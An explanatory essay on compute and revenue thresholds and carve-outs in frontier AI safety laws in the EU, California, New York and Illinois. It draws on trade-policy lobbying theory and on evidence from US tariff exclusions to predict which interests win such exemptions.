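# Exemptions and thresholds in frontier AI regulation: who wins them and what they do to safety rules

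## Exemptions and thresholds in AI laws

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws that place safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These laws cover only some models, firms and uses. A *threshold* is a number, such as an amount of computation or yearly revenue, above which a duty begins. An *exemption*, or *carve-out*, is any provision that removes a model, firm, use or sector from a duty (the *base rule*) that would otherwise apply to it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws since 2024, and all of these laws have carve-outs.

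California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) shows how much a single threshold can change a developer's legal duties. Suppose two developers train equally capable models with the same, very large amount of computation, but one earned $600 million last year and the other earned $400 million. Under the text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), both must publish a short report when they release the model, with its release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Both must report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Neither may mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a danger.

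The $600 million developer has many duties that the $400 million developer does not. It must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how it tests for dangerous capabilities, secures its models against theft, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release them. Its release reports must summarise its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses in-house. It must also run an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers.

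The penalty clause widens the gap. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, and it names only the larger class of developer. So the $400 million firm has a duty to report a dangerous incident, but SB 53 attaches no fine to its silence. (Its safety staff can still sue over retaliation.)

### Counting computation and revenue

Revenue matters only after a test of model size. A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication that a chip performs on decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP used in training is the usual measure of how much computation went into a model. A common approximation of this total is six times the number of parameters (numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text). Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or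 roughly 10^26 FLOP.

California's SB 53 starts with a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The threshold is 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computation on a model. A firm that modifies someone else's large model using little computation does not seem to meet the definition, since it did not do the original training itself.

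A *revenue threshold* is a yearly revenue above which a developer takes on extra duties. In California, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer". The total includes affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory with no sales can still count as large if a parent company with enough revenue controls it. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that grows from $100 million to $2 billion in a single year stays in the lighter class until the following January.

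SB 53 applies its compute test before its revenue test, so a company with $50 billion in revenue has no obligations under the law if its biggest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train.

### What triggers a carve-out

Model size and firm size are two of six triggers, each of which benefits different firms. The EU AI Act also uses model size, with a lower threshold than California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and only developers of models in that category must evaluate them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU threshold is less rigid than California's because a developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the category.

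The AI Act also relieves developers of some documentation duties if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public, unless the model carries systemic risk. An *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, does not qualify if its licence forbids certain uses. None of the three American state laws has an equivalent exemption. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly covers a public download of the weights.

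Sectoral exclusions depend on the type of product. The AI Act exempts AI in cars, trains and aircraft from nearly all its duties for high-risk systems and leaves it to the safety legislation of those industries. Exemptions based on purpose can put the same model inside or outside the law, depending on how it is used. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In New York, the amending bill published by the New York State Senate exempts the state's accredited universities "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models, so a university that started to sell a frontier model would lose the protection.

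The last trigger is time, which is the easiest to overlook because a law's duties look the same on paper whether they apply now or later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than California's law by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a law firm's note on the statute, gives July 6, 2026 as the signing date and January 1, 2027 as the effective date. But the heaviest duties, the audits and publishing a framework, start a year later, on January 1, 2028.

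European legislators granted a different kind of delay, after the law had passed. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed the duties for the Act's list of high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, without changing the duties themselves. The list covers eight areas, including hiring, education and policing. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticizes the amendment for only delaying those demands. Someone who wants the duties enforced could object to any delay.

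Delay is more serious when combined with *grandfathering*, which is relief for products already on the market when a rule takes effect. The original AI Act applied its high-risk duties to systems already in use only if their design later changed significantly, with a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities. If the cut-off for old systems moves with the start date, a postponement extends this relief to everything firms sell in the meantime, and the relief for those systems has no end date.

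Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses in all three state laws that let a developer meet some state duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, the clause covers incident reports. The Illinois bill has a wider version, which accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. These clauses mostly aren't exemptions, because the developer must still meet a similar duty as long as officials apply the word "equivalent" strictly. As of September 2026, Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework that developers could follow instead.

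### Scope rules in four laws

The table gives the scope rules in AI laws enacted as of December 5, 2026. So far, only California's law and part of the European one apply. The Illinois row is based on the engrossed bill (the version that passed its first chamber) and Greenberg Traurig's dates for the signed act.

| Law | When it applies | Model test | Firm test | Other limits on scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
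| EU AI Act | General-purpose models: since August 2025 (August 2027 for models already on the market). Listed high-risk uses: December 2, 2027 | Any general-purpose model; heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | None for duties on models | Excludes military, defence and national security uses, and systems built solely for scientific research. Fewer documentation duties for open-source models without systemic risk. Few duties for AI in vehicles and aircraft |
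| California, SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million | No open-source or university exemption. Gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | From January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million | Only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, and a state-backed computing consortium |
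| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million | No open-source or university exemption |

California's start date comes from Center Forward (2026), a policy group's survey of state laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the official listing of the code, gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date for the whole article. The EU's law will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

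The three American rows are nearly the same law. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that leans towards free markets, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California arrived at the pair of numbers they share after two years of drafting and one veto. Other states may well copy them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists a Michigan bill among the examples. An exemption agreed in one legislature can therefore spread well beyond the state where people first asked for it.

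The remaining differences between the states' laws are small and have reasons behind them. New York's law covers only models with some connection to the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that this limit could help the law survive a constitutional challenge, since American courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce. The limit exempts almost no developer whose model is available nationwide, so it probably protects the law more than it protects any developer.

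### Why a safety law needs a boundary

A law on AI models needs a boundary, or it would cover a student's homework project, so not every exemption is a favour to whoever benefits. It is fair to be suspicious of where the boundary is set, but there are some decent arguments against that suspicion.

The best-known reason for exempting smaller companies is the cost of compliance, much of which is fixed. If a framework and its assessments cost $3 million a year (an invented figure), a firm with $600 million in revenue would spend half a percent of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 million would spend 30 percent. The California legislature gave this reason in its findings, citing "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

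The argument is strong for the compute threshold and weaker for the revenue threshold on top of it. A chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 of them. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the training run costs around $140 million, so nobody reaches the compute threshold by accident or on a small budget. The revenue threshold therefore exempts developers that have the capital for a nine-figure training run but not yet much income. The $400 million developer from the opening case is a smaller company, but its model matches its rival's, so it is not "behind the frontier". Since its risk is the same, its exemption has to rest on what it can afford. The legislature recognized part of this problem, conceding in the same findings that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation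 may then be necessary.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the governor's request and which SB 53 cites, starts its chapter on scope with the principle that the duties on an actor should be "commensurate with the associated risk". That principle supports having a threshold, but favours one based on risk over one based on income. The report also argues that disclosure costs companies considerably less than it would if they had to start from nothing, because they already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. This weakens the cost argument for generous exemptions from a transparency law. It applies less to the Illinois audit, which a developer must buy from someone else.

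A second argument for exemptions is that they can spare regulators from reviewing trivial reports. *The California Report* notes in its chapter on incident reporting that past systems have sometimes had overly inclusive criteria, which made the useful reports hard to find. It also cites an estimate that administering mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. A state office with a few staff will learn more from a handful of serious reports than from thousands of trivial ones. The report also suggests using exemptions as a reward, so that a developer that tests enough before release and publishes a summary of the results could skip some mandatory reporting. An exemption on those terms might lead firms to do more safety work.

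Thresholds also help legislators focus on the few AI models that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Computation is an imperfect guide to danger, but a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer can tell in advance if the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test of actual capabilities would follow risk more closely, but it would be more complex, and its results would be harder to predict and verify.

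A simple numerical threshold involves a trade-off between two errors, which Michelle Lopes Maldonado sets out in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026): a broad threshold burdens fairly harmless models, and a narrow one misses dangerous ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives an example of the second error. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below 10^26 at the time, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment that supports thresholds, warns that more efficient algorithms and distillation (training a small model on a large one's output) can make a fixed figure obsolete. A fixed threshold captures more models as firms spend more on computation,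 but capable models fall below it as methods improve. An exemption can therefore grow or shrink a great deal without anyone lobbying to change it.

California has a procedure for this, but not a strong one. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and only the legislature can act on them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53, still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions to be made.

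### Two questions, and a comparison with tariffs

Some carve-outs may be sensible and others favours, but a reader of the statute cannot easily tell them apart because both come with the same public justification. One way to investigate is to look at who wanted them. The *lobbying structure* of a carve-out is who gains and who loses from it, how concentrated and organised each side is, and what access each has to the people who decide. Could someone who knew the lobbying structure in advance have predicted which carve-outs the AI laws would contain?

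New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers proportional shares of the cost of running their AI laws, so each firm that falls outside that category raises the bill for the rest. This gives large developers a reason to want their rivals covered too, though surely a minor one compared with ordinary competition.

The other question is whether exemptions *hollow out* a provision, meaning that they remove so much of the targeted risk, or so many duties, that it no longer does what it was passed to do. This is separate from the question of influence, because an industry could lobby successfully for an exemption that leaves a safety provision almost intact, and an exemption that nobody lobbied for could defeat the provision's purpose. Measuring hollowing out requires a baseline, which AI laws do not supply by themselves. SB 53 can be read as a modest rule for a few giant developers or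 as a general safety rule that exempts everyone else. The fairest baseline is probably the legislature's written aim, which for SB 53 is to reduce catastrophic risk. Researchers would then estimate how much of that risk comes from models and firms outside the duties.

Four AI laws are far too few for statistical analysis, but US tariffs provide a much larger set of exemption decisions. From 2018 the US government put special tariffs on steel, aluminium and a long list of Chinese goods, and it let firms apply for a *tariff exclusion*, permission to import a named product free of the tariff. Thousands of applications are on record, each with a firm, a product and a decision. Researchers can match them with lobbying and campaign donations to see who won. Companies don't formally apply for a threshold in an AI law, such as one set at $500 million, and there is often no public record of who proposed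 it.

The base rule is also much clearer for tariffs, since every importer of a listed product pays unless it holds an exclusion. This limits the comparison, as does the way exemptions are made. Officials decided tariff exclusions one request at a time, under a tariff that already existed. Legislators write an AI exemption for a whole class of firms, in the same bill as the obligations, and sometimes the bill would not pass without it.

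## Theory: which interests win exemptions

Government favours tend to go to small groups with a lot at stake. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A policy that gives ten firms $10 million each and costs 100 million people $1.50 each would leave the country $50 million worse off. Each firm would still have good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $1.50. Even people who care can leave the work to others, because they will share the benefit whether or not they help. This *free-rider problem* is usually worse in larger groups. It is mildest where one member is so big that it would gain from paying for the whole campaign alone.

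In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler applied similar reasoning to rules that seem to burden an industry. He argued that industries often want regulation and get it on terms that suit them, for instance because it keeps new competitors out. Olson's theory implies that firms will organise to get an exemption that would save them a lot, while Stigler's implies that some firms will want the base rule itself and will care about who else has to follow it.

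### The price of a tariff

Neither argument shows how to calculate how large a favour an industry will get. *Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) does this for tariffs, and its model became the standard one in the field.

In the model, each industry uses labour and some asset that is useless elsewhere, such as a steel mill. A tariff raises the domestic price of steel and so the income of the mill's owners. In some industries the owners have formed a lobby. Each lobby offers the government a schedule of campaign contributions: so much money for a 5% tariff, so much for 10%. The government then chooses all the tariffs at once to make the following sum as large as possible:

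G = C + aW

C is total contributions, W is general welfare (everyone's income plus the benefit they get as consumers), and a is the weight the government puts on welfare. If a is 9.8, the government will give up a dollar of welfare only for at least $9.80 in contributions.

The resulting tariff comes from comparing a gain with a loss. Raise the tariff on steel by one cent a unit. Producers gain a cent on every unit they make, consumers lose a cent on every unit they buy, and the treasury collects a cent on every unit that still comes in from abroad. These three amounts cancel out, because the country buys exactly what it makes plus what it imports. What remains is a loss on the imports that the higher price keeps out, and this loss grows with the tariff. The lobbies see a different sum. The steel lobby gets the producers' gain, while the members of all the lobbies together bear only their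 share of the cost to consumers and taxpayers. The government stops raising the tariff when the lobbies' extra gain no longer makes up for the extra loss. Written as a formula, the result is:

t/(1+t) = [(I − α)/(a + α)] × (z/e)

The symbols mean:

- t is the tariff as a fraction of the world price, so t/(1+t) is the part of the domestic price that consists of tariff.
- I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not.
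- α is the share of the population that belongs to any lobby.
- a is the weight on welfare.
- z is the industry's domestic output divided by imports of the same good.
- e is the elasticity of import demand, the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%.

Suppose that a fifth of the population belongs to a lobby (α = 0.2), a is 9.8, domestic output is four times imports (z = 4) and e is 2. For an organised industry, the right-hand side is 0.8/10 × 2, or 0.16, which gives a tariff of about 19%. For an unorganised industry, it is −0.2/10 × 2, or −0.04, which gives a tariff of about −4%, meaning a subsidy to imports. The subsidy arises because members of other industries' lobbies also buy this good, and some of their contributions go towards making it cheaper.

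Organisation has this effect even though the government favours lobby members only slightly. In the example, a lobby member's dollar counts for 10.8 in the government's sum and anyone else's counts for 9.8. If every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, then I and α are both 1 and all tariffs are zero, because the lobbies' demands cancel out. An industry therefore does best when it is organised and the people who pay for its protection are not.

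Grossman and Helpman also considered why lobbies may prefer tariffs to more efficient ways of moving income to them. Legislatures face a similar choice in AI law. A legislature worried about small developers' compliance costs could pay part of them and keep the duty in force for everyone, but the American frontier laws exempt smaller developers instead.

### Testing the formula

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in a paper also called *Protection for Sale*, tested the formula on 107 American manufacturing industries in 1983. Governments set most tariffs by negotiating with one another, which the model leaves out, so Goldberg and Maggi instead measured the share of each industry's imports that faced other barriers, such as quotas and antidumping duties. They counted an industry as organised only if its donations exceeded a natural break in the data, because every industry gave politicians some money.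 Most machinery, chemicals and transport equipment industries counted as organised, while toys, musical instruments and several kinds of leather goods did not.

The pattern of protection roughly matched the model's predictions. In unorganised industries, protection was lower where domestic output was large relative to imports. The model predicts the opposite for organised industries, and the estimate had the right sign but was not statistically significant. Adding other possible causes of protection, such as union membership or seller concentration, did not improve the fit by much. Unemployment and the number of jobs in an industry came closest to having an effect.

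Goldberg and Maggi estimated that the government gave a dollar of public welfare a surprisingly high weight, roughly 50 to 70 times that of a dollar of contributions. With a weight of a = 70, the organised industry's tariff in the example above drops from 19% to about 2%. They still rejected the idea that the government cared only about welfare. Their other estimate implies that between 84% and 88% of Americans belonged to a lobby, which is hard to believe, though the margin of error is wide.

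Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000), in *Is Protection for Sale?*, ran a similar test on more finely divided industries. They too found coefficients with the signs the model predicts, as well as a very high weight on welfare and nearly everyone in a lobby. But Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2010) reanalysed the same data using a method that does not require guessing which industries are organised, and found no support for the model. In earlier work, Krishna had concluded that the standard test was weaker than economists thought, because a simpler explanation, that protection follows surges in imports, can account for the same estimates.

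Ethier, in *Selling 'Protection For Sale'*, objects that the tests never checked one of the model's plainest predictions, that governments will subsidise imports in unorganised industries. Goldberg and Maggi acknowledge that their data could not have revealed such a subsidy, because they measured protection by the share of imports facing a barrier, which cannot be negative.

The estimated weight on welfare may also be too high. Economists infer it from low American trade barriers, so they could mistake anything else that kept barriers low for government concern about welfare. One possible cause is opposition from other industries. A steel tariff, for example, hurts carmakers, who have their own lobbyists. Bombardini (2008), in *Firm Heterogeneity and Lobby Participation*, describes work by Gawande and Krishna that adds such buyers to the model and explains low tariffs by lobbying on both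 sides. On this account, the lack of an organised opponent matters at least as much as the presence of an organised beneficiary.

Overall, the tests give decent support to the claim that organised industries get different treatment, but much less to the exact formula. The theory may therefore help predict who gets a carve-out from AI rules, but its predictions of how big the carve-out will be deserve little trust.

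### Large firms and firms that lobby alone

The standard model treats an industry as a single actor. Bombardini changed this by letting each firm decide whether to lobby. Before any money reaches a politician, a firm has to pay for things like hiring a lobbyist and working out which committee matters. This cost is about the same for every firm, but the gain from a tariff is proportional to how much the firm produces, so only the large firms lobby.

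Bombardini's version of the formula replaces I, which is either 1 or 0, with the share of the industry's output that comes from firms that lobby. If that share is 0.6 in the earlier example and nothing else changes, the tariff is about 9% instead of 19%. An industry with a few very large firms should therefore get more protection than an equally large industry of medium-sized firms, most of which would not lobby.

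The data support the claim about firm size. Of the 3,089 American firms with usable records for 1988, 478 gave money through a political action committee, a fund that donates to candidates. In 225 of 226 industries, the smallest firm that contributed was bigger than the industry's average firm. Industries with more unequal firm sizes also had more trade protection, and adding measures of firm size to the standard test increased the share of variation it explained by about a third. The effect is modest, though, and the estimates change somewhat when a few data points are dropped. Some very large firms gave nothing. Bombardini's estimate that about 2% of people belong to lobbies is far more believable than earlier estimates, but her estimate of the government's weight on welfare, 725, is even stranger than the earlier ones.

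Firms in the same industry may also want different things. Kim (2017), in *Political Cleavages within Industry*, found that much of the variation in American tariff rates is between products in the same industry. Kim argues that a firm with a distinctive product can lobby over the tariff on that product and get nearly all of the benefit itself, which removes the free-rider problem. Kim studied firms that wanted freer trade, which makes the finding more relevant to exemptions than most research on protection. Similarly, Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that firms in concentrated industries with distinctive products more often lobby individually, while firms in competitive industries with interchangeable products more often go through a trade association.

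Frontier AI looks like the first kind of industry. It has few firms, and their products and legal positions are very different. One publishes its weights, another sells only access to its models, and a third builds models mainly for its own services. One would expect these firms to lobby alone on the clauses that affect them most and leave general complaints about regulation to their trade associations.

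### Votes instead of contributions

A model with a single government doesn't explain how the members of a legislature reach agreement. *District Heterogeneity, Legislative Bargaining, and Trade Policy* (Gawande, Pinto and Pinto, 2026) instead models a legislature of districts that each make different goods. In the simplest case, one of three districts proposes a tariff and needs one other vote, so it looks for the partner that will ask for the least. Under some simplifying assumptions, the resulting tariff is a weighted average of what those two districts want, and the third district's preference has no weight. If the proposer wants a 20% tariff, its partner wants zero, and the proposer's preference gets three quarters of the weight, the tariff is 15%.

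Gawande and colleagues used 2002 production data to estimate the national tariffs that each of 433 congressional districts would have chosen. The average across districts and industries was about 52%. Actual tariffs averaged 3.5%, and other barriers added the equivalent of a further 13%. In a typical industry, only about 134 districts, less than a third, would have wanted any protection, so an industry that matters greatly to a few districts cannot win a vote on their support alone.

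This challenges the lobbying models because it explains low tariffs without assuming a government that cares 70 times more about welfare than about money. It also suggests predicting which favours a law will contain by asking first who controlled the agenda and whose vote was missing, and only then who had lobbied. The paper is theoretical and uses simulated preferences, and it does not test whether these questions predict favours better than data on contributions do.

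In the tariff model, an industry has to assemble votes to get a favour, which keeps favours small. The need for a majority probably has the opposite effect in AI law, because a safety bill's sponsors have to assemble votes to impose a duty and can offer exemptions in return. They also need the agreement of a governor who can veto the bill. A carve-out that looks like a lobbyist's victory might have been needed to pass any law at all, and the legislator who demanded it need not have met a lobbyist.

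### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can also gain from a burden that falls harder on its competitors. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*, after a 1983 paper of that name by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. The idea makes Stigler's general suspicion specific enough for a particular firm to calculate whether it would gain from a rule.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, applied the idea to AI early on. They warned that leading developers might lobby for rules that newcomers would struggle to meet, since much of the cost of compliance is fixed. The chief executives of Google and OpenAI had both already asked for more regulation. Vipra and Korinek also noted that Google, Microsoft and others had pressed the European Union to place duties on businesses that build products on general-purpose models rather than on the companies that make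 the models. Neither example establishes a motive. A chief executive who feared an accident would also have asked for regulation.

Suppose a safety duty costs every developer $20 million a year. A large developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the duty. A rival with $400 million spends 5%, and may have to raise its prices or delay a model. Say the customers who switch as a result bring the large developer $35 million in profit. If the rule has no exemptions, the large developer is $15 million better off than with no law. If the legislature exempts the rival, the large developer doesn't gain those customers and is $20 million worse off than with no law, so it has a reason to fight the exemption.

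Now suppose that if this bill fails, the legislature will pass a stricter one that would cost the giant $60 million. The giant should then support the milder bill, including the exemption. It may even propose the exemption, if that wins over enough legislators to prevent the stricter bill from passing. A firm can thus oppose an exemption for small competitors one year and endorse it the next, even though its interests haven't changed.

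For this reason, a large developer's support for a law is weak evidence of who benefits from its thresholds unless one also knows what the developer expected to happen without it. The incentive to raise rivals' costs may also be fairly weak under the American frontier laws, because a developer that can afford to train a frontier model is unlikely to go out of business over a transparency duty. That motive is more convincing where a law reaches firms with little capital or requires something expensive, such as a yearly audit.

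### From tariffs to AI rules

Some of these ideas carry over to AI law with little change, but the lobbying model needs rebuilding. Grossman and Helpman's lobbies want higher tariffs, which fall on others, whereas a developer seeking an exemption wants to reduce a legal duty that falls on itself. Models of tariff relief by Ludema and co-authors, Chor and co-authors, and Yan are closer to this case. In the rebuilt model, a lobby bids for relief, which could range from the removal of one reporting requirement to a complete exemption. Relief saves the exempted developers money but increases the chance of harm to everybody else. The government still weighs contributions against welfare.

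In a hypothetical example, releasing a group of developers from all their duties would save them $20 million a year and add $25 million a year to the expected harm to the public. Legislators would drop the least useful duties first, so the harm would rise with the square of the share dropped. Dropping half of the duties would then save half of the money but add only a quarter of the harm. A government that cared only about welfare would drop 40% of the duties, because any further exemption would add more harm than it saved. If the developers lobbied, and the lobby included almost none of the public, a government with a weight of 9.8 on welfare, as before, would drop 44%. With a weight of 70, it would drop 41%.

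In this example, officials' beliefs about the risk matter much more than contributions. Officials who think the harm is half as large as it really is will drop 80% of the duties even if they receive no contributions. The figures depend on the assumption about how harm grows, but beliefs would still matter more under many other assumptions. A developer that wants an exemption may therefore gain more by spending its money on persuading officials that its models are safe. Economists study this kind of persuasion separately, as *informational lobbying*, and Bombardini leaves it out of her model. It is also harder for outsiders to judge, since a developer may be right that a duty is useless.

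Safety exemptions differ from tariffs in several ways, the most important being who loses. When a government protects steel, carmakers can calculate what it costs them and complain. The losers from a safety exemption are people who might be hurt in an accident that has not happened, and they do not know who they are. Advocacy groups can speak for them, but the money comes from donors who have other reasons to care. In the lobbying model, only the government's own concern for welfare protects these potential victims. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about safety exemptions than about tariff favours, even when the industry and its lobbyists are the same.

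Writing carve-outs for whole classes of firms also brings back the free-rider problem. A company that seeks a tariff exclusion for its own product has a strong reason to pay for the lobbying. An exemption for all developers below $500 million in revenue benefits every firm in the class, so each would rather another paid. The problem is weaker when the class is small. Few companies can afford to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, so the class of frontier developers below the revenue threshold may have only a handful of members at any one time. New York's exemption for a state-backed computing consortium covers only one organisation. Exemptions this narrow are close to the individual favours that Kim's theory describes.

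The lobbying models also assume that every firm in an industry is on the same side. This assumption is reasonable for tariffs, since few steelmakers campaign for cheaper foreign steel, but it fails for AI because some developers want safety rules. They may hope to burden rivals, prevent stricter rules or reassure customers, or they may believe that the technology is dangerous. The industry's total lobbying spending would therefore combine money spent for a rule with money spent against it.

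Finally, trade economists have a benchmark for judging tariffs, and AI regulation has no equivalent. In the standard model of a small economy, free trade is best for the country as a whole, so any tariff is evidence that someone's interest has prevailed over the general one. Nobody knows the best set of duties for AI developers, so a firm's request for an exemption does not by itself show that granting it would put the firm's interest above the public's.

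### Five predictions

With those limits in mind, the theories still yield predictions that someone could have written down before any of the AI laws passed.

1. Carve-outs will go to groups whose members each save a lot, at the expense of many people who each lose a little. This is Olson's argument. A duty that costs five developers $20 million each should attract more successful requests for relief than one that costs 10,000 small businesses $10,000 each, although the total is the same. Generous exemptions for hobbyists or individual academics, who have little money at stake and no lobbyists, would count against it.

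2. A carve-out will be wider, and more likely to survive, if no organised group loses from it. The opponent could be a rival developer, an industry that buys AI systems or a well-funded advocacy group. If legislators grant an exemption over strong opposition from such a group, and nobody comparably strong wanted it, the prediction fails. Cases with strong lobbies on both sides do not test it well.

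3. Large firms will win more of the relief they ask for than small firms will, because they can cover the fixed cost of lobbying. The revenue thresholds in the American laws look like a counterexample, since they favour the smaller developers. They fit the theory only if someone with deep pockets wanted them, such as investors with stakes in many young companies, or a large developer that preferred this bill to a stricter one. If small developers got the thresholds without such allies, or legislators thought of them unprompted, then firm size is a poor guide.

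4. Carve-outs will match the economic aims of the people in office, such as jobs in a legislator's district or a national lead in an industry. Gawande and colleagues' model implies this, because each legislator bargains for the local economy. Goldberg and Maggi's weak results for employment and unemployment point the same way. The prediction is easy to confirm by accident, since a lobbyist can describe almost any exemption as good for growth. A fair test would use aims that officials had stated before anyone proposed the exemption.

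5. Lobbying will have more influence where officials decide individual cases by vague criteria that outsiders cannot check. A politician pays for harming the public only if the public can see the harm, so secrecy works like a lower weight on welfare. In the earlier tariff example, cutting that weight from 9.8 to 3.8 raises the organised industry's tariff from 19% to 67%. A figure such as $500 million in a statute is open to everyone's inspection once it is there, although the bargaining that produced it may not have been. The European Commission has more discretion when it decides whether a developer has successfully contested the presumption that its model carries systemic risk. If the prediction is right, then among firms with equally good cases, those with better connections should win more often under the second kind of rule than under the first.

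## Tariff data: which firms won exemptions

Between 2018 and 2020, American firms and trade groups filed about 52,700 requests for exemption from a set of tariffs on Chinese goods, and officials granted 12.9% of them. These decisions are the best available evidence on whether the theoretical predictions are correct.

### The exclusion process

In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), an agency under the president, found that China's policies on technology and intellectual property were unfair to American companies. It retaliated under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 by imposing tariffs in stages. Lists 1 and 2 covered about $50 billion of yearly imports at 25%. List 3 covered another $200 billion, initially at 10% and then at 25% from May 2019. List 4A covered about $120 billion at 15%, a rate USTR later halved.

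Importers complained that they could buy some of these goods only in China, so USTR let them apply for exclusions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the process in GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021). Officials weighed five factors:

- whether the product was available outside China
- whether the tariff would cause "severe economic harm" to the applicant or other American interests
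- whether the product mattered to Chinese industrial programmes such as "Made in China 2025"
- whether an exclusion would undermine the purpose of the tariffs
- whether customs officers could tell the product apart from similar ones

No single factor decided a case. USTR most often refused requests because the company had not shown severe economic harm, but it never defined the term. Reviewers used their judgment about how big the company was and whether it could absorb the cost.

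Reviewers had little time for each request. Five or six lawyers handled the 14,000 requests on Lists 1 and 2. USTR hired contractors for the later lists, where the first reviewer spent an average of 10 to 15 minutes on each request and the second spent 7.5 to 15. A single memorandum covered 4,416 refusals for the Trade Representative to confirm. The refusal rate rose from 66% on the first two lists to 95% on the last two. Officials thought the increase might reflect differences in the products.

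GAO's auditors also found gaps in USTR's records. In one of the 16 case files they read, USTR's General Counsel had approved a request that staff had recommended refusing, and had left the comment box empty. USTR sent rejected applicants a letter with the main reason but gave no reasons for approvals. GAO did not allege favouritism, but an official could have favoured an applicant without recording why, and in theory connections matter most under those conditions.

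An exclusion applied to the product, so any importer could use it, including the applicant's competitors. This makes the process slightly more like an AI exemption, which also covers everyone in a class, but the resemblance is weak because USTR usually described the product very narrowly and most product categories that attracted requests had fewer than three requests.

### Donations to the president's party

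Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied 7,015 requests from publicly listed companies, of which USTR approved 14.6%. They measured donations from the companies' political action committees in the 2016 election cycle, two years before the tariffs, so firms could hardly have been donating to win exclusions. They then estimated how the chance of approval varied with donations relative to the firm's assets, holding constant factors such as size, profitability, industry and product type.

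Firms that donated more to Republicans, who held the presidency, were more likely to win approval, and firms that donated more to Democrats were less likely to. The average request had a 14.6% chance of approval. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much firms' donations vary) in Republican donations was associated with a rise of 3.94 percentage points, to about 18.5%. The same increase in Democratic donations was associated with a fall of 3.40 points, to about 11.2%. Personal donations by the firms' executives showed the same pattern, and donations to senators were more strongly associated with the outcome than donations to politicians in general.

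These results held in many checks, including when Fotak and colleagues dropped firms from Republican-leaning states, compared firms within the same state and controlled for each firm's number of employees. Total lobbying spending also seemed to help, by 2.15 points per standard deviation, but that estimate lost statistical significance in several checks.

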